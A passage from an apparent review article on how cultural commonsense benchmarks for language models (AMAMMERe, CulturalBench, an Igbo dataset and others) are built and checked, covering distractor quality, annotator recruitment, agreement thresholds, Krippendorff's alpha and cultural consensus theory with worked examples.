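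BERT and RoBERTa chose the American answer more often than the Ghanaian one, even on the Ghanaian versions of the questions. This is expected, because both models had been fine-tuned on answers from the datasets that the study set out to correct.

The researchers also tested whether the writing style of the Ghanaian answers made the models less likely to choose them. They gave the models the four options without the context or question. Llama3-70B chose the Ghanaian answer 41.8 percent of the time and the American one 41.6 percent. It favored American answers only when given the question, so the style of the answers is unlikely to be the cause. The evidence against a style effect is weaker for RoBERTa, which chose the American answer 35 percent of the time and the Ghanaian one 25 percent without the question.

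The same test reveals a weakness in the distractors. Two of the four options are each correct in one of the countries, so random guessing would find one of them half the time. Llama3-70B did so 83 percent of the time without seeing the question. Some of this may be legitimate inference, since a model that sees a piggy bank, a susu box and a wishing well can guess that the question is about coins. But the distractors are also easy to dismiss because they were the lowest-rated answers, even though the first-round instructions called for distractors that took some thought to rule out.

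Weak distractors matter more for testing whether a model knows Ghanaian customs at all than for the main comparison, where the real choice is between the Ghanaian and the American answer. When Llama3-70B could choose only between the Ghanaian answer and the Ghanaian distractor, it was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the equivalent American pair. The gap between the countries was about half as large as with all four options. This suggests that much of the problem was the model choosing the American answer on Ghanaian questions, although a test with two options also leaves less room for a gap. Distractors like those in *Macaron* would make this part of the test harder.

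### Recognizing a marker and acting on it

Five of seven models chose the decorated tree for the question about Kojo's Bronya. As with the Cantonese soup, they may have failed to recognize the cultural marker, or recognized it but not answered accordingly. AMAMMERe cannot show which, because it includes no question about where the scene takes place. Llama3-70B's explanation mentioned the Christmas season, but the model could have inferred what Bronya was from the options about Christmas trees and Santa.

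Miao and colleagues separated the two steps in their test of measurement units. They wrote matched conversations with no cultural clues, one or two implicit clues, or an explicit statement of the user's country. Models identified the country about 80 percent of the time with one clue and almost always with two, but they were much less likely to answer in that country's units. Most of the difference disappeared when they were instructed to work out the user's background first. Asking a model which country Kojo lives in, before or after the original question, would be an easy addition to AMAMMERe.

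Implicit markers can still have a strong effect. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which of two names is more common. The models did better when the question was in English and mentioned the country than when it was in the local language and did not. Most of the gaps were over ten percentage points. Putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller. The tests covered Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, so a word as rare in English text as "pesewas" might have less effect.

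Acquaye and colleagues could have checked this by comparing results on the 200 explicit questions with those on the 150 implicit ones, but they did not report the two separately. Two of their three prompts also complicate such a comparison because they named the cultural setting, so a model did not need to recognize the marker. With the prompt that gave no setting, Llama3-70B answered 74 percent of the American versions and 55 percent of the Ghanaian ones correctly. The more widely quoted figures of 77 and 60 percent seem to combine all three prompts.

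The results of that prompt by topic show where the difference lies.

| Topic | Questions | American version: correct | Ghanaian version: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social customs and lifestyle | 118 | 83 | 62 |
| Architecture and housing | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Food and drinks | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Gender roles, marriage and family | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Geography | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Social customs account for 21 of the 33 additional questions that the model got right in the American version. The other topics have too few questions to rank with confidence. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that geography was easy in both countries because it is well documented, but this is based on nine questions.

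Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities when nothing indicated the country. A person might also ask which country was meant. AMAMMERe's unspecified questions require a choice among four options, so they cannot show whether a model would detect that it needs more information.

### What the choice of questions rules out

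Because Acquaye looked for questions that Ghanaians would reject, AMAMMERe cannot show how common such questions are in the original datasets. The paper does not report how many items Acquaye read to find the 200, or how often the Ghanaian volunteers rejected the original gold answers. The volunteers wrote and rated new answers, and the final vote was on those.

A random sample would answer both questions. A researcher could draw 200 items from each dataset, show them with their original options to people in both countries, and count how often each group rejects the gold answer. The American group is essential because some gold answers are wrong. The sample would also include customs that Acquaye might not have considered different.

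The model results have the same limitation. The difference of 17 percentage points was measured on questions chosen because the countries were expected to differ. Llama3-70B would presumably have shown a smaller difference on a random set of everyday questions, many of which have the same answer in both countries.

### Who the volunteers were

The volunteers in both countries were mostly young, probably partly because they were recruited through social media and institutions, including Academic City University College in Ghana and the University of Maryland. More of the Ghanaians came from Greater Accra than from any other region, and the largest ethnic groups were the Akan and Ga-Dangme. More of the Americans came from the Northeast than from any other region, and most were Asian or White. The American group had more men than women, while the Ghanaian group was more balanced.

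Each question also had few respondents. Each country had 27 surveys, nine in each of three rounds. If each volunteer had filled in one, there would have been about five Ghanaians or four Americans per survey, and fewer in the early rounds, since more people took part in the last one. The perfect average rating for the piggy bank may therefore come from only a few people.

Acquaye and colleagues acknowledge that their method may present the views of larger ethnic groups as Ghanaian culture. Each of the three rounds makes this more likely, because an answer from a smaller group has to come up among a few volunteers, then get high ratings from people who may not know the custom, and finally get at least three-quarters of the votes. As with the Hindu annotators in Bangladesh, recruiting more people from smaller groups would help only if the answer key recorded their answers separately.

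All volunteers had to be fluent in English, which narrows the group further. An English-only dataset also cannot be used to measure whether models do worse in other languages. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) has questions about Ghanaian culture in both English and Twi, a major form of Akan. On open-ended questions about pictures, an automatic judge gave Google's Gemini 34.6 percent in English and 33.9 percent in Twi, but it gave one smaller model 29.2 percent in English and 6.9 percent in Twi.

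### Whether three rounds were worth the effort

The study has no comparison with a simpler method, such as having Acquaye write the Ghanaian answers alone and an American colleague write the American ones. If new volunteers had approved just as many questions produced this way, the first two rounds would have added little except a record of how people rated the answers.

The numbers offer some evidence that the last round was useful. The ratings alone would have given all 225 questions a gold answer, but the final vote did not sufficiently support that answer for 50 of them, more than a fifth. A dataset builder who stopped after the second round would have kept those 50. Some may have been good questions that failed because of one or two dissenting votes, so the share with a wrong gold answer was probably lower.

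There is less evidence for having volunteers write the distractors. It guarantees that the wrong answers come from the right culture, but the models could rule out most of them without being given the question. A builder with few volunteers might do better to have local people write the correct answers and vote on the final questions, and use the time saved in the second round to improve the distractors.

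No later study seems to have repeated all three rounds for another pair of countries. The dataset still has 525 questions on Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, and was last updated there in October 2024. One group that contributed to *Global PIQA* also reused PIQA questions, correcting errors and selecting about 100, but it chose many of them for their relevance to American or British life, such as questions about Thanksgiving and American football.

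*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which presents a dataset about the Igbo people of Nigeria, takes an approach closer to AMAMMERe's. Its creators wrote new questions separately and then reviewed each one together. Native speakers checked every item, and the creators revised or removed those on which there was no agreement. Revision can save a question that AMAMMERe's last round would have dropped, but people who discuss an item together may talk each other into agreement. The guidelines excluded customs that vary by region and so have several valid answers. This makes the answer key less ambiguous, but it removes regional customs before anyone can vote on them.

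## Checking items before they enter the dataset

The writer of a question knows what it is supposed to mean, so they can easily overlook a second reading or a second good answer. Dataset builders therefore ask other annotators to check finished items for these faults. The annotators may rate each answer separately, choose among all the options, or discuss the item as a group, and the method affects which faults they can find.

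### Rating one answer at a time

A checker who sees all the options only has to find the best one, even if none of them is good. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) instead showed people a question with only one of its answers. They drew 125 items at random from Social IQa, with three options each, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, with five. Five people rated each of the 1,000 answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In a separate task, people saw all the options and voted for the best.

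In 22.4 percent of the items from each dataset, the answer with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. In one of these, from Social IQa, Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed," and the question is how Ash will feel.

| Answer | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |

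"Proud" has the highest average but is not the gold answer. All three feelings fit the story, and their ranking depends on very few people's ratings. If the person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, "relieved" would have tied with "proud".

Palta and colleagues also found that the smaller the gap between the two highest-rated answers, the less people agreed when they voted with all the options in view. The ratings for Ash show why. If each person who rated "proud" is paired with each person who rated "relieved", "proud" has the higher rating in nine of the 25 pairs, "relieved" in three, and the other 13 are ties. A voter who finds both answers very likely still has to pick one, and something as minor as the memory of an old exam may decide it, so the vote can split even though everyone has understood the question. Such small influences rarely matter if one answer is very likely and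 the next is barely possible.

A mismatch between the ratings and the answer key does not prove that the key is wrong. Judging from the paper's averages, the gold answers in the mismatched items trailed the highest-rated answers by only about half a point, a gap that a single rater could cause. When people saw all the options, the majority still chose the gold answer in about 70 percent of the mismatched items, compared with more than 90 percent of the others.

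### Faults that ratings find and miss

Palta and colleagues looked for faults in all 56 mismatched items and in 56 randomly chosen items without a mismatch. They found a prominent fault in most of the mismatched items but in few of the others. They do not report whether they knew which group each item came from, and knowing could have influenced what they noticed. The most common faults were ambiguity and options that did not fit the question.

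| Fault | Question | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What might you do plenty of when you watch a film with friends? | "Enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" are all acceptable |
| Option does not fit | In what regions of a town would you have found a dime store? | "Old movie" and "past" are not regions of a town |
| Incoherent question | A flower grew tall to compete for sunlight. What did its neighbor do? | Nothing explains who or what the neighbor is |
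| No good answer | Skylar went back to check the stove. What did Skylar need to do before this? | The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster" |

Datasets other than these two also have doubtful answer keys. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports new human answers to items from nine AI benchmarks. On average, people gave the published answer only 69.7 percent of the time.

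Ratings are less useful for finding weak distractors. A distractor that nobody would believe widens the gap between the answers' ratings and makes the item look sound. In the CommonsenseQA items, the lowest-rated option averaged 1.43, close to "impossible". *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* used a language model to check HellaSwag, another commonsense dataset, and found utterly implausible wording in the wrong options of 85.1 percent of questions. A wide gap means people will probably agree on the answer, but the question may still be too easy to test anything.

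The method is also expensive. Palta and colleagues spent $1,052 on the ratings and votes combined, or about $4.20 per item. At that rate, checking all of CommonsenseQA would cost more than $50,000.

### What American raters cannot show

All the raters lived in the United States, spoke English as their primary language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They would probably have agreed that people drink soup before the main dish, so the unspecified soup question would have passed with a wide gap. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 250 gold answers people in other countries would reject, or whether an item that divided these raters would have a clear answer elsewhere.

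Recruiting raters in several countries helps only if the builder keeps each country's ratings separate. If every American rater gave an answer a 5 and every Chinese rater gave it a 1, the average would be 3, the same as if everyone had found it merely plausible. AMAMMERe kept the Ghanaian and American ratings separate.

### From 3,000 questions to 1,696

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) relied on votes by local people to check its questions about 45 countries and regions. The question writers first considered how their culture differed from mainstream American culture. They then described a custom in a sentence or two, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. A language model turned the description into an English question with four options, which the writer could edit.

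The writer then tried to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the question incorrectly. The website suggested ways to do this, such as adding "not" to the question or using an American custom as a distractor. Trying to fool a model makes questions harder, but it also makes checking more important, because a model can fail on a question that is ambiguous or has a wrong gold answer.

Help from a language model did not clearly save time. In a trial with 27 people, those with help took an average of 162 seconds to draft a question and those without it took 183, a difference that could be due to chance. People with help then spent longer revising.

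The writers chose their own topics. Food accounts for 14 of the 36 Italian questions in the finished dataset, and religion for 10 of the 42 Israeli ones. These numbers are weak evidence about Italy or Israel. Some writers could contribute as many as seven questions, so two people who liked cooking could have written all 14 Italian food questions. The checkers may also have agreed more readily about some topics than others, which would change the mix of questions that passed.

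The writers produced more than 3,600 questions. The researchers removed those that did not concern a particular region, which left just over 3,000. For each region, they recruited five checkers on Prolific who held its nationality and had mainly lived there before the age of 18. Checkers could tick as many of the four options as they thought correct. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five checkers ticked it, and the researchers discarded questions with no correct option. This left 1,696 questions, of which 1,554 had one correct option and 142 had several.

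More than 40 percent of the questions failed this check, about twice the share that failed the final vote for AMAMMERe. Some of the difference may be because the writers were trying to mislead a model. The checkers could also reject a question, which the AMAMMERe volunteers apparently could not do.

Letting checkers tick several answers prevents a common mistake. If they had to choose one utensil that Chinese people use every day, they would all choose chopsticks, and "spoon" would look wrong. Ticking both lets the answer key include both. But an answer still counts as correct only if at least four of the five checkers tick it. If three tick "spoon", the dataset treats it as incorrect, just as if nobody had ticked it.

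With only five votes, chance also affects the result, as it does with the same rule in INDICA. Larger panels can give unstable results too. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their American raters into two random halves, each with about 11 people per statement, and scored how widely each half shared the beliefs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Their statements included aphorisms and lines from political campaigns, which probably divide people more than everyday customs do.

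### Letting checkers reject a question

Chiu and colleagues also let the checkers mark a question as unanswerable, for example because no option was correct, or say that they didn't know enough to answer it. Without these choices, checkers who don't know the answer have to guess, and the builder can't tell a guess from an informed vote. The two responses may also need different remedies.

| What the checkers do | Likely cause | What the builder can do |
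|---|---|---|
| Nearly all tick the same option | A shared custom, or an obvious answer | Keep the item if the distractors are sound |
| They tick different options | Unclear wording, local differences or chance | Ask for reasons or collect more votes |
| Most choose "no correct option" | A missing answer or a false premise | Rewrite the item |
| Most choose "no knowledge" | Trivia, or a custom of a smaller group | Drop the item or ask that group |

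Chiu and colleagues used the "no knowledge" responses to recover some questions that had failed the check. People in England may not know a Welsh custom, so the researchers sent failed questions about Welsh customs to people living in Wales. They could do this only for groups within the United Kingdom and the United States, because Prolific had no similarly detailed filters for most other countries. Questions about a custom limited to one part of Nigeria, for example, were not rechecked.

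Palta and colleagues also recommend a "not applicable" or "question does not make sense" option. Their own raters could only choose one of five scores and leave an optional comment. A score of 1 could therefore mean either that an answer was grammatical but impossible or that it made no sense.

Letting annotators reject questions helps only if builders act on the rejections. Annotators for *BLEnD* could say that a question did not apply to their culture, but *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* points out that the dataset includes a question about the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria, where people do not observe the holiday. Builders should also compare how often each checker rejects questions, since checkers can finish a paid task quickly by answering "no knowledge".

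### When the options give the answer away

Local checkers can confirm that an answer is right without noticing that it is too easy to guess. Chiu and colleagues tested for this with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. For each item, they chose the option whose numbers were closest to those of the country's name, as "chopsticks" might be to "China". Without using the question, they got 40.4 percent of the items right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

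The writing instructions probably contributed to this by encouraging writers to use American customs as distractors, which can leave the correct answer as the only option associated with the country. As with the foreign distractors in *BLEnD*, a test-taker can then succeed by matching a custom to a country. Some of these associations are real cultural knowledge, so a high score on this test does not make every matching item worthless. But the test takes little effort, and a builder could run it before recruiting checkers and ask the writers for new distractors where matching gives the correct answer.

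Chiu and colleagues instead made a second version in which a model judges each option as true or false and must get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models they tested but now long overtaken, scored 89.6 percent on the multiple-choice version and 61.4 percent on this one. They suggest that models had been guessing the most likely option.

Much of the drop could come from the scoring alone. A model that judges each option correctly 88.5 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all four right for about 61 percent of questions (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61). Counting an option as true only if at least four of the five checkers ticked it may also lower the score. If three checkers ticked "spoon", a model that calls it true gets the whole question wrong.

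### Where the human score came from

Chiu and colleagues compare the models with a human score of 92.4 percent. They do not describe testing new people on the finished questions, and they report the same score for both versions, although the second is much harder to pass by guessing. The score therefore probably comes from the five checkers whose votes determined the answer key.

The arithmetic supports this but doesn't prove it. Each correct option had four or five votes, so the checkers' average agreement with a single-answer key would have to be between 80 and 100 percent. If all five agreed on 62 percent of the questions and four agreed on the other 38 percent, the average would be exactly 92.4 percent. Other combinations of evidence could produce the same figure.

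If the score comes from these votes, it does not fairly measure how well people would do. The checkers could not have scored below 80 percent, because the researchers had removed the questions on which the checkers disagreed more. Comparing human and model scores is especially doubtful for the true-or-false version, because a checker who ticked the correct option and one other may count as right, while a model that did the same would fail the question.

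A fair test would give the finished questions to residents of each country who had not worked on them, as some *Global PIQA* groups did with native speakers. This could be difficult in smaller annotator pools. Prolific had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh, and the five checkers made up at least a sixth of them.

### Separate votes and joint review

The Igbo benchmark has 296 questions, each in Igbo and English, covering six areas of life, including kinship, funerals and proverbs. Its creators met to discuss the questions and check their accuracy, translation and ambiguity before native speakers reviewed them.

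Discussion can reveal why people disagree. For example, one question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. If two reviewers gave different answers, discussion might reveal that they came from different areas, and the writer could then name the area in the question. A vote would show only that they disagreed, but it would record how many people disagreed before anyone could influence them. The paper on the Igbo benchmark does not give the number of reviewers or removed questions, so its rejection rate cannot be compared with CulturalBench's.

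Joint review does not reliably catch weak distractors either. The Igbo guidelines warned against obviously wrong options and assigned each distractor to a type of misunderstanding, such as a Western assumption or a Yoruba or Hausa custom. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 96.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English. One question is about a proverb on sharing resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. In one of its distractors, people must divide resources strictly into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A test-taker who has never heard the proverb might reject this option because of its extreme wording. Reviewers who know the proverb don't need such clues and may not notice them.

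The models did much worse without answer options. On 59 sampled questions in both languages, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. A single native speaker graded the explanations, and a more lenient grader might have found a smaller difference, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the options helped considerably.

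Builders can combine the two methods by having checkers vote separately, discuss only the items they disagree on, and send the revised versions to new voters. If some checkers are likely to defer to others, such as students to a professor, the group could exchange anonymous written reasons instead, as the annotators for *VariErr NLI* did.

### Own belief and expected agreement

Checkers also need to know whether to report their own view or what they think others believe. For example, a woman may disagree with the statement "A wedding guest should bring cash" because she dislikes the custom, but know that most people around her would agree. If she gives only her own view, her vote could count against a real custom, but if she reports only what others think, the builder will not learn that she disagrees.

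| | Expects most others to agree | Expects most others to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that guests should bring cash | She shares what she sees as the usual view | She sees her view as unusual |
| Disagrees | She knows of the custom but does not support it | She thinks most people reject it too |

Whiting and Watts (2024) collected both kinds of answer in the American survey whose data Nguyen and colleagues later used. *Commonsensicality*, a summary by their research group, CSSLab, reports surprisingly little variation by characteristics such as race or political leaning. All the participants lived in the United States, so this does not show whether people in different countries would also agree.

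Nguyen and colleagues combine the two answers in a score for each statement:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict the majority view

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people are evenly divided and 1 when they all agree or all disagree with a statement. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 0.73. Awareness is 0.95 because 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree, and the combined score is 0.83.

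*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* applies the same distinction to checking answers. Two annotators independently judged seven possible answers to each of 250 questions, three meant to be right and four meant to be wrong. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for their own beliefs and 0.91 for what they expected of others. The paper calls a person's own belief "awareness" and expected agreement "consensus", almost the reverse of how Nguyen and colleagues use the terms. Figures from the two papers are therefore better matched by the wording of the questions than by these labels.

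The human check showed that some wrong answers written by a language model were unreliable. After disagreements between annotators were settled, the dataset's labels were correct for only 73.6 percent of the items whose options took the form "neither A nor B". Such an answer is wrong if people find either A or B plausible. The check covered only about 5 percent of the dataset's 4,999 questions, so similar faults probably remain in the rest.

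People can agree more about what others think and still be wrong. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how differently people understand words for things such as animals and politicians, found that people usually expected about two-thirds of others to share their answer. They expected this even when almost nobody shared it, and raised their estimates only when actual agreement was very high. Someone from a small religious group might therefore in good faith report its wedding customs as those of the whole country.

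A builder can ask checkers whether they agree with an item and whether they expect most people to agree, then compare the predictions with the actual answers. If 80 percent of checkers expect most people to agree but only 40 percent agree themselves, people may recognize the custom but no longer support it, or they may be wrong about what others believe. The second question should also name the group that "most people" refers to, which Whiting and Watts left undefined.

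## Turning many answers into one answer key

Suppose a dataset builder asks five people from one country what guests bring to a wedding. Three answer cash, one answers household goods and one answers jewelry. The builder could make "cash" the gold answer, drop the question for lack of agreement, give more weight to people who seem to know more, or keep all the answers with their counts. The right choice depends on whether the two who didn't answer cash are mistaken or are correctly describing what their own families do.

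### What a threshold keeps

Most builders set an agreement threshold, such as the rule of four out of five in CulturalBench and INDICA. If a share *p* of the population would give an answer, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen members give it is:

chance = 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For an answer that 70 percent of people hold, this is about 53 percent. At 90 percent it is about 92 percent.

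| Share of the population giving the answer | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 | At least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 60% | 68% | 34% | 8% | 5% |
| 70% | 84% | 53% | 17% | 24% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% | 33% | 63% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% | 96% |

Stricter rules therefore favor customs that nearly everyone shares, which makes the culture look more united in the finished dataset. Suppose a dataset starts with 100 questions about customs that 90 percent of people follow and 100 about customs that 70 percent follow. The four-of-five rule would keep about 92 of the first group and 53 of the second. A rule requiring all five to agree would keep about 59 and 17.

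The effect is stronger when several groups must all pass. If 70 percent of people in each of five regions give their region's usual answer, the chance that all five regions pass the four-of-five rule is 4 percent. If 90 percent do, the chance rises to 65 percent. Madhusudan and colleagues could compare all five Indian regions only on questions that had passed in every one, so those questions probably concern customs that are unusually uniform within regions.

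With the same threshold, a larger panel more reliably separates customs above it from those below it. A custom that 70 percent of people follow is less likely to pass by chance with 16 of 20 votes than with four of five. A vote of four out of five is also weak evidence of how many people in the population follow a custom. If every share was equally likely beforehand, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent.

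### What Krippendorff's alpha can show

Builders often publish Krippendorff's alpha to show that their annotators agreed. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance level depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two annotators judge 100 yes-or-no statements about customs and agree on 90. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, alpha is 0.80. If all 90 shared answers are "yes", alpha is −0.05, because two people who nearly always say "yes" would agree about that often by chance. Annotators who know the customs well can therefore get a very low alpha if every statement is true, a problem the dataset builder can avoid by including false statements.

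A high alpha shows that the annotators answered consistently, but they could still all come from one city or share a mistake. It also matters what they agreed about. INDICA's two reviewers, for example, agreed perfectly, but they were judging whether answers matched, not the customs themselves.

A low alpha can have several causes. Suppose four people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions and alpha is 0.33. Each of them may know 58 percent of the answers and guess the rest. Or two may come from one community and two from another, with each pair agreeing on every answer but the two communities' customs matching on only half of the questions. The builder needs better-informed annotators in the first case and two answer keys in the second. To tell the cases apart, the builder has to check which annotators agree with each other.

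### Estimating knowledge from agreement

Cultural consensus theory uses this pattern of agreement. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who knew neither the answers to their questions nor which people were well informed. They started from the idea that tennis players agree with each other about tennis more than non-players do, because players draw on the same knowledge.

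The theory gives each person a competence, *D*, which is the probability of knowing the answer to a question without guessing. Someone who doesn't know picks one of the *L* options at random, so:

chance of a correct answer = *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*

With five options, a person whose competence is 0.7 will be right 76 percent of the time.

Two people, *i* and *j*, can give the same answer because both know it, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both guess the same option. Adding up these probabilities gives:

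chance of agreement = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

The builder can observe how often two people agree, *M*, and work backward:

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*L* × *M* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

One pair of people gives only the product of their two competences. Three people form three pairs, which is enough to find all three competences. With more people, there are more pairs than unknowns, so a computer finds the values that fit best.

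Suppose Ama, Kofi and Esi answer 400 questions about Ghanaian customs, each with four options.

| Pair | Same answer | Share of questions | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama and Kofi | 262 | 0.655 | 0.54 |
| Ama and Esi | 235 | 0.5875 | 0.45 |
| Kofi and Esi | 190 | 0.475 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ama and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence: 0.54 × 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Kofi's 0.6 and Esi's 0.5.

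On one question, Ama picks A while Kofi and Esi pick B. A majority vote would choose B. Consensus theory instead calculates how likely these three answers would be if each option were correct.

| If the correct answer is | Ama picks A | Kofi picks B | Esi picks B | All three | Probability given their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.925 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.0116 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.0109 | 0.47 |
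| C or D (each) | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that all four options were equally likely beforehand. A comes out slightly ahead, against the majority.

The lead is too small to rely on, so a sensible builder would ask more people. If Ama's competence were 0.89, B would win, and even with 400 questions the estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04.

The formula in the original paper's appendix is wrong for questions with more than two options. It uses the chance of giving any wrong answer instead of the chance of giving that particular wrong answer. In this example, it would give A a probability of 0.68 and B only 0.21.

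Romney and colleagues tried the method on a quiz whose answers they knew. They gave 40 true-or-false questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Competence estimated from agreement alone had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, which most of the students believed. (It was Kirk Douglas.)

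They then used only four of the students, two strong and two weak, and still recovered 37 answers. These four had split evenly on ten questions, so a majority vote could not settle them. Weighting the students by competence gave the right answer to seven of the ten.

People can be wrong about what others do, even though customs, unlike trivia, have no outside fact to settle them. If many people shared the same misconception, the method would give a wrong answer, as it did with Burton.

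Romney and colleagues also calculated how many people the method needs for true-or-false questions. With an average competence of 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95 percent of questions with 99 percent confidence, but with an average of 0.5, the method needs 23 people. Five annotators may therefore be enough for customs that everyone knows, but not for those that many people are unsure about.

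### Testing for a single shared key

These calculations rest on three assumptions: everyone shares one answer key, people answer independently, and each person is equally competent on every question.

Dataset builders can easily violate all three assumptions. Americans and Chinese do not share an answer key for the unspecified soup question. Annotators who copy from the same language model do not answer independently. They agree with each other on almost everything, so the method will rate them as highly competent and give them more weight than a majority vote would, which counts each annotator once.

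Competence also varies by topic. Romney and colleagues cite a study of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people, in which women could identify more varieties of manioc than men. In simulations, the method worked despite fairly large differences in difficulty between questions, but Romney and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any single question. That limitation matters less to anthropologists who want a general picture of a belief system than to dataset builders, who mark models right or wrong on each item.

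The usual check for a shared key starts with a table of how much each pair of people agrees, corrected for guessing. If there is one key, each entry is the product of the two people's competences, so a single factor should explain nearly the whole table. The first factor's eigenvalue, which measures how much it explains, should be several times as large as the second's, and nobody should have a clearly negative competence. For the students' quiz, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

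A study of beliefs about illness in a Guatemalan town shows how a group's answers can fail to support a single answer key. Townspeople sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they called for hot or cold remedies. On contagion, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the second 8 percent. On hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first factor. Analyzing the other 12 separately did not help. Romney and colleagues concluded that these townspeople had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had assumed that such beliefs were shared in Latin America.

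An agreement threshold would have given a more mixed result. By the published counts, at least 80 percent of people agreed about contagion for 22 of the 27 diseases, but about hot and cold remedies for only five. One of the five was rheumatism, which 20 of the 23 people put in the same class. If everyone had been guessing, that much agreement on even one disease would have been unlikely. The eigenvalue test correctly indicated that the questions about hot and cold remedies had no shared key as a whole, but a dataset builder could still reasonably keep a few of them.

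Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Researchers commonly take a first eigenvalue more than three times the second as a sign of a single culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied this rule to panels of four personas, all played by the same language model, who judged 310 moral dilemmas. The panels for all 20 countries passed, with a median ratio of about 23 for one model and 22 for another. The personas in each panel agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that they resembled anyone in the country.

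### When a minority has its own key

A panel can also pass when some of its members follow different customs. Suppose eight people from a large religious group and two from a small one answer many yes-or-no questions about ceremonies. All ten know their own group's customs perfectly, and the two groups agree on three-quarters of the questions. The first eigenvalue is then about six times the second, and every competence is positive. The eight get competences close to 1, but the other two get only about 0.55, as if they had guessed almost half their answers.

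*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) explains why such groups are hard to detect. In its model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers: each person's correlation with their own group's key, and the correlation between the two keys. If the keys are nearly the same, their correlation is close to 1 and the second group barely shows up in the eigenvalues. A group much smaller than the main one can also go unnoticed.

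Their model can divide people into groups, each with its own answer key. In one test, 66 people rated how important 30 habits were for good health, and the model that fit best had three keys, for groups of 39, 14 and 13 people. The largest group saw little need to avoid genetically modified food, while the other two considered avoiding it much more important. The three keys were fairly similar overall, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.68. The eigenvalues had at first suggested two groups, but the researchers chose three after comparing how well the versions fit.

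In simulations, Anders and colleagues could identify groups as small as six people if each person answered 30 questions. Most cultural datasets have only about five annotators per country, so a dataset builder who suspects that answers vary by religion or region has to recruit enough people from each group.

The model of Anders and colleagues works with ratings on a continuous scale. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, extended the approach to ordered categories, which would suit plausibility ratings from 1 to 5. The model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* estimates the number of answer keys from the data. It also represents each question's subject numerically, so it can predict a group's answer to a question that nobody in the group has seen. These predictions could help dataset builders choose what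 to ask next, but they can't replace answers from the group itself.

Earlier consensus models also need many questions on one topic. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) discusses methods that work on a single question. One is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent say an actor named Burton did not play Spartacus, but people expected only 15 percent to say so, the method chooses the minority's answer. This makes sense for facts, because those who know the truth often know that most people get it wrong. For customs, the same pattern might only mean that people underestimate how common a minority practice is.

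### Competence in the World Values Survey

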